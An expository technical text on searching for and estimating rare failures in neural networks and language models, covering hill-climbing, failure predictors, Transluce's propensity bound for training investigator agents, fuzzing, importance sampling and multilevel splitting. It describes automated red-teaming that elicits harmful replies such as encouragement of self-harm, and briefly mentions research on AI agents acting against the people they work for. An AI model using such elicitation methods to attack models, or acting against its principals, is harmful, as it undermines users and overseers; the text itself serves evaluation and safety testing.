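A method that takes less computation is to try a random change and keep it only if the score rises. If the score is roughly linear nearby, a random step in n dimensions raises it on average about 0.4/√n times as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, counting rejected steps as zero. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, about 140 random trials therefore match one gradient step. However, most of each accepted change is in directions that don't affect the score. With steps of length 0.1, the search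 needs about 1,400 trials to raise the score as much as moving one unit along the gradient would. It accepts around 700 of them, which together move the image about 2.6 units in directions that don't affect the score. Shorter steps reduce this movement but require more trials.

Random changes work on text too, where the tester can delete a character, replace a word or ask another model for a paraphrase. But if the tester sees only sampled replies, each comparison requires many of them. If an edit doubles a prompt's failure probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the tester needs roughly 12,000 replies to each version to detect the change with reasonable confidence. If the probability started at one in a million, detecting a doubling would take about 12 million replies to each version.

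When each run is slow or expensive, testers can fit a *surrogate*, a fast model trained on the inputs tried so far to predict the score of a new one. They use the surrogate to find the most promising input, run the real system on it, and add the result to the surrogate's training data. In Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate predicts both a score μ and an uncertainty σ. The tester might choose the input with the highest μ + κσ, where a larger κ directs more of the tests to inputs with uncertain predictions.

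### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

A surrogate learns very little from a system that passes almost every test, so Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. In 2018, they tested it on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated racetrack, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid on its feet, and it failed if the humanoid's head dropped below a set height.

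While training the agent, the researchers recorded each episode's starting condition, the agent's stage of training, and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. When the agent's training added random variation to its actions, the network also received the amount of variation. All the data came from training that the agent needed anyway.

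A simplified case shows why old failures can be informative. Suppose the failure probability is a product g(x)h(θ), where g measures how difficult the starting condition x is and h measures how weak the agent θ is. An early agent that fails 1,000 times as often as the final agent provides 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The final agent's h(θ) is very hard to learn because that agent almost never fails. But the search uses only the order of the predictions, and h(θ) doesn't affect the order because it multiplies every prediction by the same number.

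To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starting conditions from the reference distribution, ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with fresh batches until the agent failed. They did not search for the input with the highest prediction overall, because it might be hard to find and the predictor might be wrong about it. Because their method ranks random inputs and never changes them, random testing could in principle have produced every failure it found. The table gives the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure, as the median of five agents with the range in brackets.

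| Task | Random testing | Guided by the predictor | Reduction in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The reduction in time was smaller, because the predictor also took time to train. For the humanoid, 77 hours of random testing became 6 minutes of guided testing plus 70 minutes of training, which is 61 times faster. For the car, 2.7 hours became 1.1 minutes plus 5 minutes of training, which is 27 times faster.

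A simpler method is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. On the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than with random testing but 300 times more than with the predictor. For one of the five humanoid agents, none of the old failures recurred, so the search fell back on random testing. The predictor did better because it generalised from old failures to new postures.

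Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate failure rates, by testing difficult starting conditions more often and giving each resulting failure less weight. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions for finding one failure, because estimating the rate requires accounting for every kind of failure.

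The method depends on the final agent failing in ways related to the failures of earlier versions. If training fixed every early weakness and introduced a new one, the predictor would steer the tests away from the new one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and they suggest estimating failure rates by running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the number of tests needed. Their evidence that failures stay related comes from only two tasks.

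### The propensity bound

Anyone with access to a language model's probabilities can compute how likely it is to give a particular reply, even one it would almost never produce. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses this to train *investigator agents*, language models that learn to write prompts that draw out a described behaviour from a target model. Transluce trains the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries prompts and receives a reward for each. Schwettmann (2025) explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, that rewards for a rare behaviour are very sparse because almost every early prompt receives zero reward.

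Transluce's solution is a lower bound, called the *propensity bound* (PRBO), on how strongly a prompt elicits the behaviour. Let F be the set of replies that show the behaviour, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x. The probability of the behaviour is the sum of p(y|x) over all replies in F. This sum has far too many terms to compute, and sampling from the target almost never produces a reply in F.

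So the tester samples from a *proposal model* q instead, such as a copy of the target altered to show the behaviour readily. Suppose for now that q can produce every reply in F and nothing else. Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(y|x) turns it into an average over replies from the proposal model:

P(F|x) = E_q[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ].

*Jensen's inequality* states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For the numbers 1 and 9, for example, the logarithm of the average is 1.61 and the average of the logarithms is 1.10. Applying the inequality gives

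log P(F|x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) ].

The tester can estimate the right-hand side by sampling replies from q and computing the probability of each under both q and the target. The two sides are equal when q produces the failing replies in the same proportions as the target does. Suppose there are only two failing replies, with probabilities of 9 in 10 million and 1 in 10 million, so the true failure probability is one in a million. If q produces them 90% and 10% of the time, the bound is exactly one in a million, but if q produces each half the time, the bound falls to 0.6 in a million.

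The bound gives the investigator agent a reward before any failure has occurred. Suppose a new wording makes every failing reply a thousand times more likely, raising their total probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹. Any practical test of either wording will produce only acceptable replies, but the bound rises by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, as long as the proposal model's replies stay the same. The agent can therefore learn that the new wording was an improvement.

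In practice a proposal model sometimes misses the behaviour, and a reply can match a description partly. The training reward therefore includes a judge's score S, which is 0 for a full match and negative for anything less. For a reply y sampled from q, the reward is

R = λS(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x),

in the notation of Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, where λ sets how much the score counts. By the same argument, the average of R is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of e^(λS) over the target's own replies. That average also includes partial matches, so this version does not strictly bound the probability of a full match.

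A low bound is poor evidence of safety. If the proposal model phrases its failing replies in ways that the target rarely would, the bound can be tiny even though the target often fails using different wording. An average mismatch of 0.1 nats per token over a 200-token reply lowers the bound by 20 nats, a factor of nearly 500 million.

In a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce says it trained agents to elicit specified behaviours from openly available models, including Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5, using realistic prompts in ordinary language. In an example from Schwettmann's talk, an agent wrote a message in the voice of an anxious, depressed user, and Qwen encouraged the user to injure themselves. Burzyński and colleagues found that the reward was much less reliable for agents trained on one behaviour than for agents trained on several at once.

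By July 2026 Transluce was running such searches on a large scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six openly available models, with over 175,000 transcripts. One search method used access to the model's internals to change prompts gradually towards a behaviour, and another wrote and tested prompts in large numbers. The behaviours range from encouraging self-harm to oddities such as a DeepSeek model replying in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

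### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A search can also work without a score for how close each input is to causing a failure. *Fuzzing* is a long-established way of testing software by randomly changing inputs and looking for crashes. *Coverage-guided* fuzzing keeps a changed input for further changes if it triggers something new, such as a line of code that no earlier input reached, whether or not it is closer to causing a failure.

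A neural network runs much the same code on every input, so counting the lines that run does little to distinguish one input from another. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) uses the network's activations instead. The tool picks an input from its collection, favouring recent additions, and changes it slightly. It then runs the network on the changed input, records the activations of one or a few layers, and measures their distance from the most similar earlier activations. If that distance exceeds a set threshold, the tool adds the changed input to the collection. A separate check tests whether the failure has occurred.

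The researchers first used the tool to look for numerical errors that make a network output "not a number". They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately flawed loss function. The classifier had a validation accuracy of 98%, and no image in the dataset triggered the error. The fuzzer found an input that did in all ten runs, while ten runs of random search with 100,000 samples each found none. It is not obvious how to apply gradient ascent to this problem, because there is no natural measure of how close an ordinary number is to "not a number".

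In a second experiment, Odena and Goodfellow compared a digit classifier with a copy that used 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. The two classifiers agreed on all 10,000 test images. By changing each pixel by at most 0.4, the fuzzer found disagreements near 70% of the images tried, while random search with the same number of changes found no new ones. In 24 hours, the fuzzer got a small language model trained on Shakespeare to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to produce one. This comparison is weaker evidence because it used only one run of each method.

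Novelty can be a poor guide when most new activations have nothing to do with failure. Odena and Goodfellow themselves rejected a popular coverage measure, the share of neurons that some test input has switched on, because 25 random digit images are enough to bring it close to 100%. In *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, Duan, Che and Yang (2026) argue that maximising coverage wastes tests on changes that don't affect the network's decision. They also criticise methods that always follow the steepest direction, because these tend to find the same failure repeatedly.

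Their tool, BayesWarp, is a recent attempt to avoid both problems on images. It first chooses a few regions to change, using a saliency map that shows which pixels most influence the decision. It divides these regions into a coarse grid with one adjustable number per cell, which leaves far fewer numbers to search over. It then uses Bayesian optimisation to look for changes that raise the network's confidence in one particular wrong class and lower its confidence in the original class. After a fixed number of attempts, the tool moves on to another wrong class, even if it has already found failures.

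If t is the confidence in the wrong class and o the confidence in the original class, BayesWarp's score is

λt − (1 − λ)o,  with λ = t/(t + o).

Substituting λ into the formula gives (t² − o²)/(t + o), which equals t − o, although Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that gradually shifts the emphasis from lowering o to raising t. This score is also nearly flat when the network is almost certain of the right answer, for the reason that made log probabilities preferable in the previous section.

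In Duan and colleagues' tests on three image datasets and six networks, the tool still found more failures, and more varied ones, than other tools with access to the network's internals did with the same number of changes. The choice of regions, the uncertainty-aware search and the rotation through wrong classes probably explain this result.

### Local maxima

A hill-climbing search can stop at a *local maximum*, an input that scores higher than everything nearby but isn't a failure. A failure may lie only a little further away. To keep searching, testers can restart from other inputs, sometimes accept a change that lowers the score, or use larger steps. None of these guarantees success, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no failures.

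Searching for the wrong kind of failure causes a similar problem. A tester looking for one described behaviour in a chatbot could come very close to a different failure without noticing, just as a tester looking for a poodle error in the panda picture could miss the much closer "indri" error.

Gradients can also disappear. If a network first rounds each pixel to black or white, an infinitesimal change to a grey pixel has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient ascent then stays where it started, even though a larger change to the same pixel could alter the network's answer. Methods that try finite changes can still make progress.

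### Mistakes by the judge

Searches also find inputs that the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a failure on one acceptable reply in 10,000, and real failures occur once in a million replies. Even in random testing, only about 1% of the reported failures would be real. A search can make this worse because it favors changes that raise the score, even when the score rises only because the judge made a mistake.

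When Chowdhury and colleagues searched for replies that recommended self-harm, their first judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. They found that automated searches often exploited such mistakes, especially when the real behaviour was hard to elicit. They therefore ran a search using a draft of the judge's instructions, and a person labelled the transcripts it found. Wherever the judge disagreed with the person, a language model revised the instructions, and they repeated the process until the judge and the person agreed consistently. Random transcripts would have been less useful, since few would have revealed the mistakes that a search exploits.

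### Found failures and failure rates

Finding a genuine failure shows only that the failure rate isn't zero. Uesato and colleagues' predictor led to a fall about once in 33 episodes, for an agent that fell once in 110,000 episodes under the reference distribution. Treating the search's success rate as the failure rate would have overestimated it by a factor of more than 3,000. A search that is slow to find anything can lead to an underestimate, if it starts in the wrong place and misses a common failure. Wu and Hilton use related searches to estimate failure rates, but they have to correct for how much more often their method tries failing inputs.

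In a post on AI agents that act against the interests of the people they work for, Anthropic (2026) similarly describes its results as what researchers found when they searched for such behaviour under controlled conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues did measure rates, by sampling many new replies to the prompts they had found. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. These figures are prompt failure probabilities, so they don't measure how often real users would send similar prompts.

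Failures found by search can still matter to ordinary users. In a post on out-of-character replies, Anthropic gives examples of queries that a real user might type, each of which led to a serious violation of the model's intended character. Developers can train a model on failures like these, but they also need to know how common such queries are to decide which failures are most urgent. Schwettmann suggests measuring behaviour directly on real user data where it is available, and Transluce is also building realistic simulated users to compare models.

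## Estimating how often inputs cause a rare failure

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, point out that for a car in city traffic it is trivial to show that some failure exists. It is more useful to know how often failures happen. A tester can estimate this from a search only by correcting for how the search chose its inputs. *Importance sampling* does this by weighting each failure. *Multilevel splitting* breaks one tiny probability into several larger ones, each of which a modest number of tests can measure.

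### Importance sampling

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the reference distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate p is the sum of D(x)f(x) over all inputs. Now choose another distribution Q, the *proposal distribution*, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x), as in the derivation of the propensity bound, gives

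p = Σ D(x)f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · f(x) = E_Q[ f(x) · D(x)/Q(x) ].

The tester therefore draws inputs from Q, weights each failure by D(x)/Q(x), and averages over all the draws. The expected value of this estimate is exactly p, as long as Q gives some probability to every failing input.

Suppose a system fails on two types of input, A and B, and each type makes up one millionth of the reference distribution. The failure rate is two in a million. A good proposal distribution might draw each type a quarter of the time. Each failure counts as 0.000001/0.25, or four millionths, and about half the draws are failures, so the average is two millionths, which matches the failure rate. With 1,000 draws, the relative error is about 3%. Random testing would need about 500 million inputs to reach the same error.

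A poor proposal distribution can produce an estimate that is far off but has a small calculated error. Suppose the tester knows about type A but has barely explored type B, and so draws A half the time and B once in 100,000 draws. Each A failure then counts as two millionths and each B failure as 0.1. Averaged over endless repetitions, the estimate is still exactly two millionths. But 99% of runs of 1,000 draws include no B. These runs give an estimate near one millionth, half the true rate, with a calculated error of only about 3%. In nearly all the other runs, a single B failure raises the estimate to about 100 millionths, about 50 times the true rate.

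A typical run shows no sign of the problem. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) note in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* that estimates of rare events often come out too low, because a few very high estimates offset many low ones in the average. A tester who runs the method once will therefore probably get a low estimate.

The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failing inputs, in the same relative proportions as the reference distribution. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing p and all the failures, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

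### Multilevel splitting

Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951, for estimating how often particles pass through a material. It uses the same kind of score as a hill-climbing search, written s(x) and set so that it reaches zero when the failure happens. The tester places a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0 on the way to failure and writes

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given that s reached the level before).

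In the adaptive version, the levels are set during the run:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the reference distribution and score them.
2. Set the next level at the score that the best 100 inputs reach. The estimated probability of reaching it is 10%.
3. Discard the other 900 inputs, and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy. Reject any change that takes the score below the level. Otherwise accept a change from x to x′ with probability D(x′)/D(x), or always if x′ is at least as probable as x.
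5. Score the new inputs and return to step 2. When at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs are failures, stop and multiply the share of failures by the earlier fractions.

The acceptance rule in step 4 is the *Metropolis–Hastings* rule for changes that are equally likely in both directions. It spreads the copies out until they resemble a random sample from the reference distribution, restricted to inputs that score above the current level. A hill-climbing search keeps only changes that raise the score, so it doesn't account for how probable its inputs are. Splitting lets the score rise or fall as long as it stays above the level, and the inputs move towards failure only because the level rises.

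If p is 10⁻⁸ and 10% of the inputs pass each level, the tester needs eight levels, because 0.1⁸ = 10⁻⁸. At 1,000 samples per level, that takes 8,000 samples in total. An estimate of a fraction s from N independent samples has a relative variance of (1 − s)/(sN), a term that also appears in Sinha and colleagues' error formula for a related method. At each level, this is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. When the errors are small and independent, the relative variances of the eight estimates add up to 0.072, so the relative error in the estimate of p is √0.072, or about 27%. Random testing would need about 1.4 billion inputs to reach the same relative error.

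The comparison overstates the advantage of splitting for two reasons. First, each small change in step 4 requires a run of the model, so 8,000 samples can require far more than 8,000 runs. With 1,000 changes per copy at each of the seven later levels, the total is about seven million runs, still 200 times fewer than random testing needs. Second, the copies are not independent, because each survivor has about ten descendants. If 1,000 samples at each later level were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the relative error would be about 80%.

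### First use on neural networks

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to use multilevel splitting to measure the robustness of neural networks. Earlier work on formal verification tried to prove that no input in a given region causes a failure, but when failures existed, it did not show how common they were.

Webb and colleagues began with a network small enough to verify formally. It took six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicted whether they would collide. The benchmark listed 500 safety properties, 172 of which could be violated. They ran splitting with 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 changes per input, and compared its estimates with those from testing ten billion random inputs per property. Both methods correctly returned zero for the 328 properties that could not be violated. Splitting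 found violations of all 172 others, while random testing returned zero for eight of them. A typical run took three seconds with splitting and three minutes with random testing. Where violations were common enough for random testing to measure, the two estimates agreed closely.

If the true failure rate is zero, the level in splitting can keep rising without ever reaching failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen limit, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment, and return zero. A result of zero is statistical evidence that failures are rarer than the limit, but it does not prove that there are none.

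Splitting gives the right answer on average if step 4 produces perfect samples. Webb and colleagues found that estimates for rarer events became biased when they kept a larger share of the inputs at each level, such as half instead of a tenth. Inputs with more dimensions also needed more changes per copy, so 250 changes gave acceptable accuracy for images of handwritten digits but not for colour photographs from CIFAR-10. On a photograph classifier with about two million parameters, the method's estimates matched those from random testing and took 5 to 15 minutes each instead of an hour.

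Webb and colleagues also used these estimates to follow a digit classifier as it learned to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Failures became rarer among random changes of up to 0.2. But training had a side effect among changes of up to 0.3, where failures began to increase again after about 20 rounds.

These rates describe random changes to an image. Webb and colleagues warn that when someone is deliberately looking for a failure, the distance to the nearest one may matter more than the rate. They also warn that splitting may miss the nearest failure because it may belong to a set too improbable for the method to detect.

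### Adding gradients

Webb and colleagues make their small changes at random, which is inefficient when the network's gradient could show which changes bring an input closer to failure. But the gradient is little help with a hard level, because acceptance changes abruptly at the threshold. Tit and colleagues replace each hard level with a smooth penalty. They multiply each input's probability by e^(−βV), where V is how far the input falls short of failure, and raise β in stages. When β is zero, the inputs follow the reference distribution, and as β grows, only failures keep any appreciable probability. Sinha and colleagues had used a similar penalty in simulations of rockets and self-driving systems.

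Tit and colleagues tested their gradient methods on a linear model whose exact failure rate they could calculate, counting each gradient as two runs of the model. When the failure rate was one in a million, the gradient methods beat Webb and colleagues' method with few runs, but the advantage disappeared as the number of runs grew. When it was one in a trillion, the gradient methods were clearly better even with many runs. A linear model is an easy case for gradients, since the direction towards failure is the same everywhere.

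### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton extended the problem to language models in 2024. They counted a failure whenever the model's highest-scoring next token was a particular target token, which a computer can check instantly. Their inputs are strings of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens. One distribution contains random English words, another random fragments of Python code that end in a colon, and another hexadecimal characters. For each distribution and model, they picked up to 256 target tokens whose true rates, as estimated from 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many random inputs, a tester would have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion token.

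They compared two kinds of importance sampling with two ways of extrapolating from ordinary inputs.

**The gradient sampler (ITGIS)** changes the probability of each token at each position. The *logit* of a token is the model's raw score for it. At position i, the sampler uses

Qᵢ(token) ∝ Dᵢ(token) · exp(sᵢ(token)/T),

where sᵢ is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to that token. A token that tends to raise the target's logit becomes more likely. The temperature T controls how strongly: a high T keeps Q close to the reference distribution, and a low T concentrates it on a few tokens. Since the average gradient depends on Q and Q depends on the average gradient, the sampler starts from the reference distribution and updates both after every batch of 256 inputs. It makes an importance sampling estimate from each batch and averages all 256 estimates.

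The gradient sampler treats every position separately. It would do badly if, for example, the target's logit were high only when the last two tokens matched, because no single token would raise the logit on its own.

**The random-walk sampler (MHIS)** can handle such combinations because it scores the whole input. If M(x) is the target's logit on input x, the proposal distribution is

Q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

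The sampler can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through it, replacing one token at a time. It uses the gradient to suggest each replacement, then applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule to accept or reject it. It discards the early part of the walk and weights the failures among the remaining inputs. The weights also require the constant that makes Q sum to 1, which the sampler estimates from the same walk.

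**Recombined activations (QLD)** can give an estimate without any failing input, which would matter if there were failures that no search could find. The method runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each set of activations into two parts: a, which lies along a direction that favours the target token, and b, which is the rest. It chooses the split so that a and b are uncorrelated, then assumes that they are independent. Any a can then be paired with any b, so the 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

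The benefit of recombining depends on how the failure arises. If the failure requires both an unusual a and an equally unusual b, the method needs only about 1/√p inputs, or 10,000 for a rate of 10⁻⁸. If an extreme a is enough by itself, recombining doesn't help, and the method needs 100 million inputs, the same as random testing. The method also assumes that a and b are independent, so it overestimates the rate if they are extreme together less often than they would be by chance.

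**The Gaussian fit (GLD)** records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit and fits a bell curve to it. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap reaches zero, five standard deviations above its average. The probability of this is about 3 in 10 million. (Wu and Hilton use a slightly different formula with adjustable constants.) The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, would give about 7 in 10,000.

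To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true rate p and an estimate e, it is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.7 for an estimate of a tenth of the true rate, and 1.4 for an estimate of ten times the true rate. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The last row shows the lowest loss possible when every token gets the same estimate, which is roughly what random testing would achieve on this budget.

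| Method | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sampler | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk sampler | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

The gradient sampler was best on the one-layer model, the two samplers nearly tied on the two-layer model, and the random-walk sampler was clearly best on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models behave less like linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. This explanation fits the design of the two samplers, but three tiny models are little evidence for a trend. The type of input mattered at least as much as model size. On the four-layer model, the random-walk sampler had a loss of 0.55 on prompts with a repeated pattern, compared with 2.30 for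 the gradient sampler. On Spanish text, the random-walk sampler did worse, with a loss of 2.19 compared with 1.66.

Even the best average loss on the four-layer model, 1.48, is poor. A method would get the same loss by underestimating every rate by a factor of 3.8, or by overestimating each one by a factor of 11.

The samplers also used more compute than the shared budget suggests, because they need a separate search for each target token, whereas the recombination method uses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 tokens. The recombination method improved only up to a point when given many more inputs, and it remained worse than the samplers. Wu and Hilton conclude that the assumption of independence was limiting it.

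A real failure rarely consists of a single token, which a developer could just block. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the study, also acknowledges in its summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that more advanced samplers might have done better. ARC did not build them because it was more interested in methods that don't have to find a failure.

### Splitting inside the model

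Splitting is awkward to apply to text because even the smallest edit may change the score a lot. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this by splitting in activation space, where changes can be arbitrarily small. They use Wu and Hilton's models, input distributions and target tokens. Their score is the difference between the target token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens.

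Making small changes in the right proportions requires knowing how probable each set of activations is, which the method estimates by fitting a Student-t distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce. The distribution's heavier tails made a large difference, because in tuning, versions that used a normal distribution typically had about five times the loss. This method also assumes independence, in this case among the rescaled activations. Splitting may also reach activations that no text would produce, and the estimate still counts them.

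Parulekar and Liu also criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, and the two samplers often return zero for the rarest tokens because they never find a failing input. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which also turned the zeros into small positive numbers. A tester facing a real rare failure doesn't know the true rate, so they couldn't make this adjustment.

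Their alternative, the *shifted-power Bregman loss*, stays finite at zero. For a true rate p, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ |t − p| · (t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where t runs between p and the estimate. The small constant ε prevents the loss from becoming infinite. The exponent α sets the relative cost of guessing too low. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by a factor of ten both cost about 2.96. If α is 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, and underestimating costs almost five times as much as overestimating. An estimate of zero is still heavily penalised. With α at 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu use there, returning zero for a one-in-a-billion token costs about 3,000.

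The ranking of methods changes with α. At α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombined activations did better than splitting. The recombination method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. A developer who mainly fears missing a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer recombination, while one who must choose which of many possible failures to investigate would probably want the less biased method.

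Neither method is precise on individual tokens. Across the methods compared, the spread of errors from token to token ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Splitting's advantage was also mostly on the rarest tokens, where the "true" rates are uncertain because they are based on only a handful of observed failures.

### Learning where failures concentrate

Some failures share a feature that a tester can learn to look for. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied school mathematics problems that language models almost always solve. They turned nine problems into templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. The model answered each version several times, and the researchers counted only the most common answer, which removed many random mistakes.

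The remaining errors were highly concentrated on particular numbers. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method* to build a proposal distribution from such patterns. They started by drawing every name and number with equal probability. After each batch, they calculated how often each value appeared among the versions that failed, and shifted the proposal distribution a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. After ten batches, they used the final distribution for importance sampling.

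They also guard against mistakes like the one in the A and B example by drawing a fixed share λ of the inputs from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ. If λ is 10%, a million draws include about 100,000 ordinary inputs. At a failure rate of 0.025%, these would contain about 25 failures, so the tester would probably notice an important group that the proposal distribution had missed. At a failure rate of one in a billion, they would almost certainly contain none, so the safeguard would be of little use.

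For a given precision, the reduction in the number of inputs needed ranged from none to a factor of 156. The largest reduction was for Gemini's multiplication error, where two numbers together identify most of the failures. On the template with the fraction 2/7, the method reduced the number of inputs by a factor of 2.4 to 5.4. A rough calculation puts the limit there at about 1/0.18, or 5.6, because if the other 18% of failures are spread evenly, the tester still needs nearly ordinary sampling to measure them. The method made almost no difference when a model's errors had no strong pattern, as with Gemini on a template where it failed 2.6% of the time.

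Models that look equally good on an ordinary test failed at different rates. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. All three fall well short of "five nines" (99.999%) reliability, which allows a failure rate of at most 0.001%. Where Kim and colleagues saw no failures, they could only put an upper bound on the failure rate of about five in a million.

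The cross-entropy method uses yes-or-no results, so it has to find some failures by chance before it can start. Splitting can make progress before finding a failure because its score distinguishes between inputs that pass. The cross-entropy method is therefore best suited to failures that random testing could find, but whose frequency would take too long to measure that way.

### Estimates for black-box models

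*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to models that a tester can reach only by sending prompts and reading replies. Its tool, RareTrap, measures two kinds of waste: replies of at least 20,000 tokens, and replies that are almost entirely repetition. Both can be naturally scored by how close a reply comes to failure. For example, a reply of 5,000 tokens is closer to the 20,000-token threshold than one of 500.

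Text is awkward to change in small steps, so RareTrap makes its small changes to a list of 200 numbers instead. In the reference distribution, each number follows a bell curve. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 points in the embedding space of a second language model, the *surrogate*, and replaces each point with the nearest token. The 40 tokens form the prompt. A small change to the numbers may replace a few tokens or none. The tester always knows how probable the numbers are, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule is easy to apply. The method doesn't require access to the internals of the model under test.

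RareTrap's reported minimum of 200 prompts applies only to common failures. It begins with 200 random prompts, and if at least 20 of them lead to a failure, it reports that share and stops. This ordinary random testing was enough in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. In the other 24, RareTrap used splitting and needed between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts.

It also produced estimates for two commercial models. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, did so on about 0.03%. Claude's figure partly reflects its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts.

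Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against random testing in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from random testing. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate at rates much lower than those they checked. They warn that ties can bias the estimates, for example when many different lists of numbers produce the same prompt.

### What the rates refer to

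Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, and their own results show how important this warning is. They repeated many of the tests with a different surrogate, which changes the prompts but not the model under test.

| Model tested | Failure | Rate with Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate | Rate with another surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | Long reply | 0.93% | 54.5% (its own embeddings) |
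| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 5.0% | 0.088% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long reply | 7.2% | 8.6% (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |
| Qwen3-14B | Long reply | 0.39% | 0.33% (its own embeddings) |

In the first two rows, the rate changes by a factor of more than 50, although the model and the definition of failure stay the same. At most one figure in each of those rows could match the rate in real use, and probably neither does. The procedure doesn't require the 40 tokens to form a sentence, and people seldom send unrelated tokens to a chatbot. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning produced more than 20,000 tokens on each of the 200 prompts with either surrogate. It would be almost unusable if it did the same with ordinary questions.

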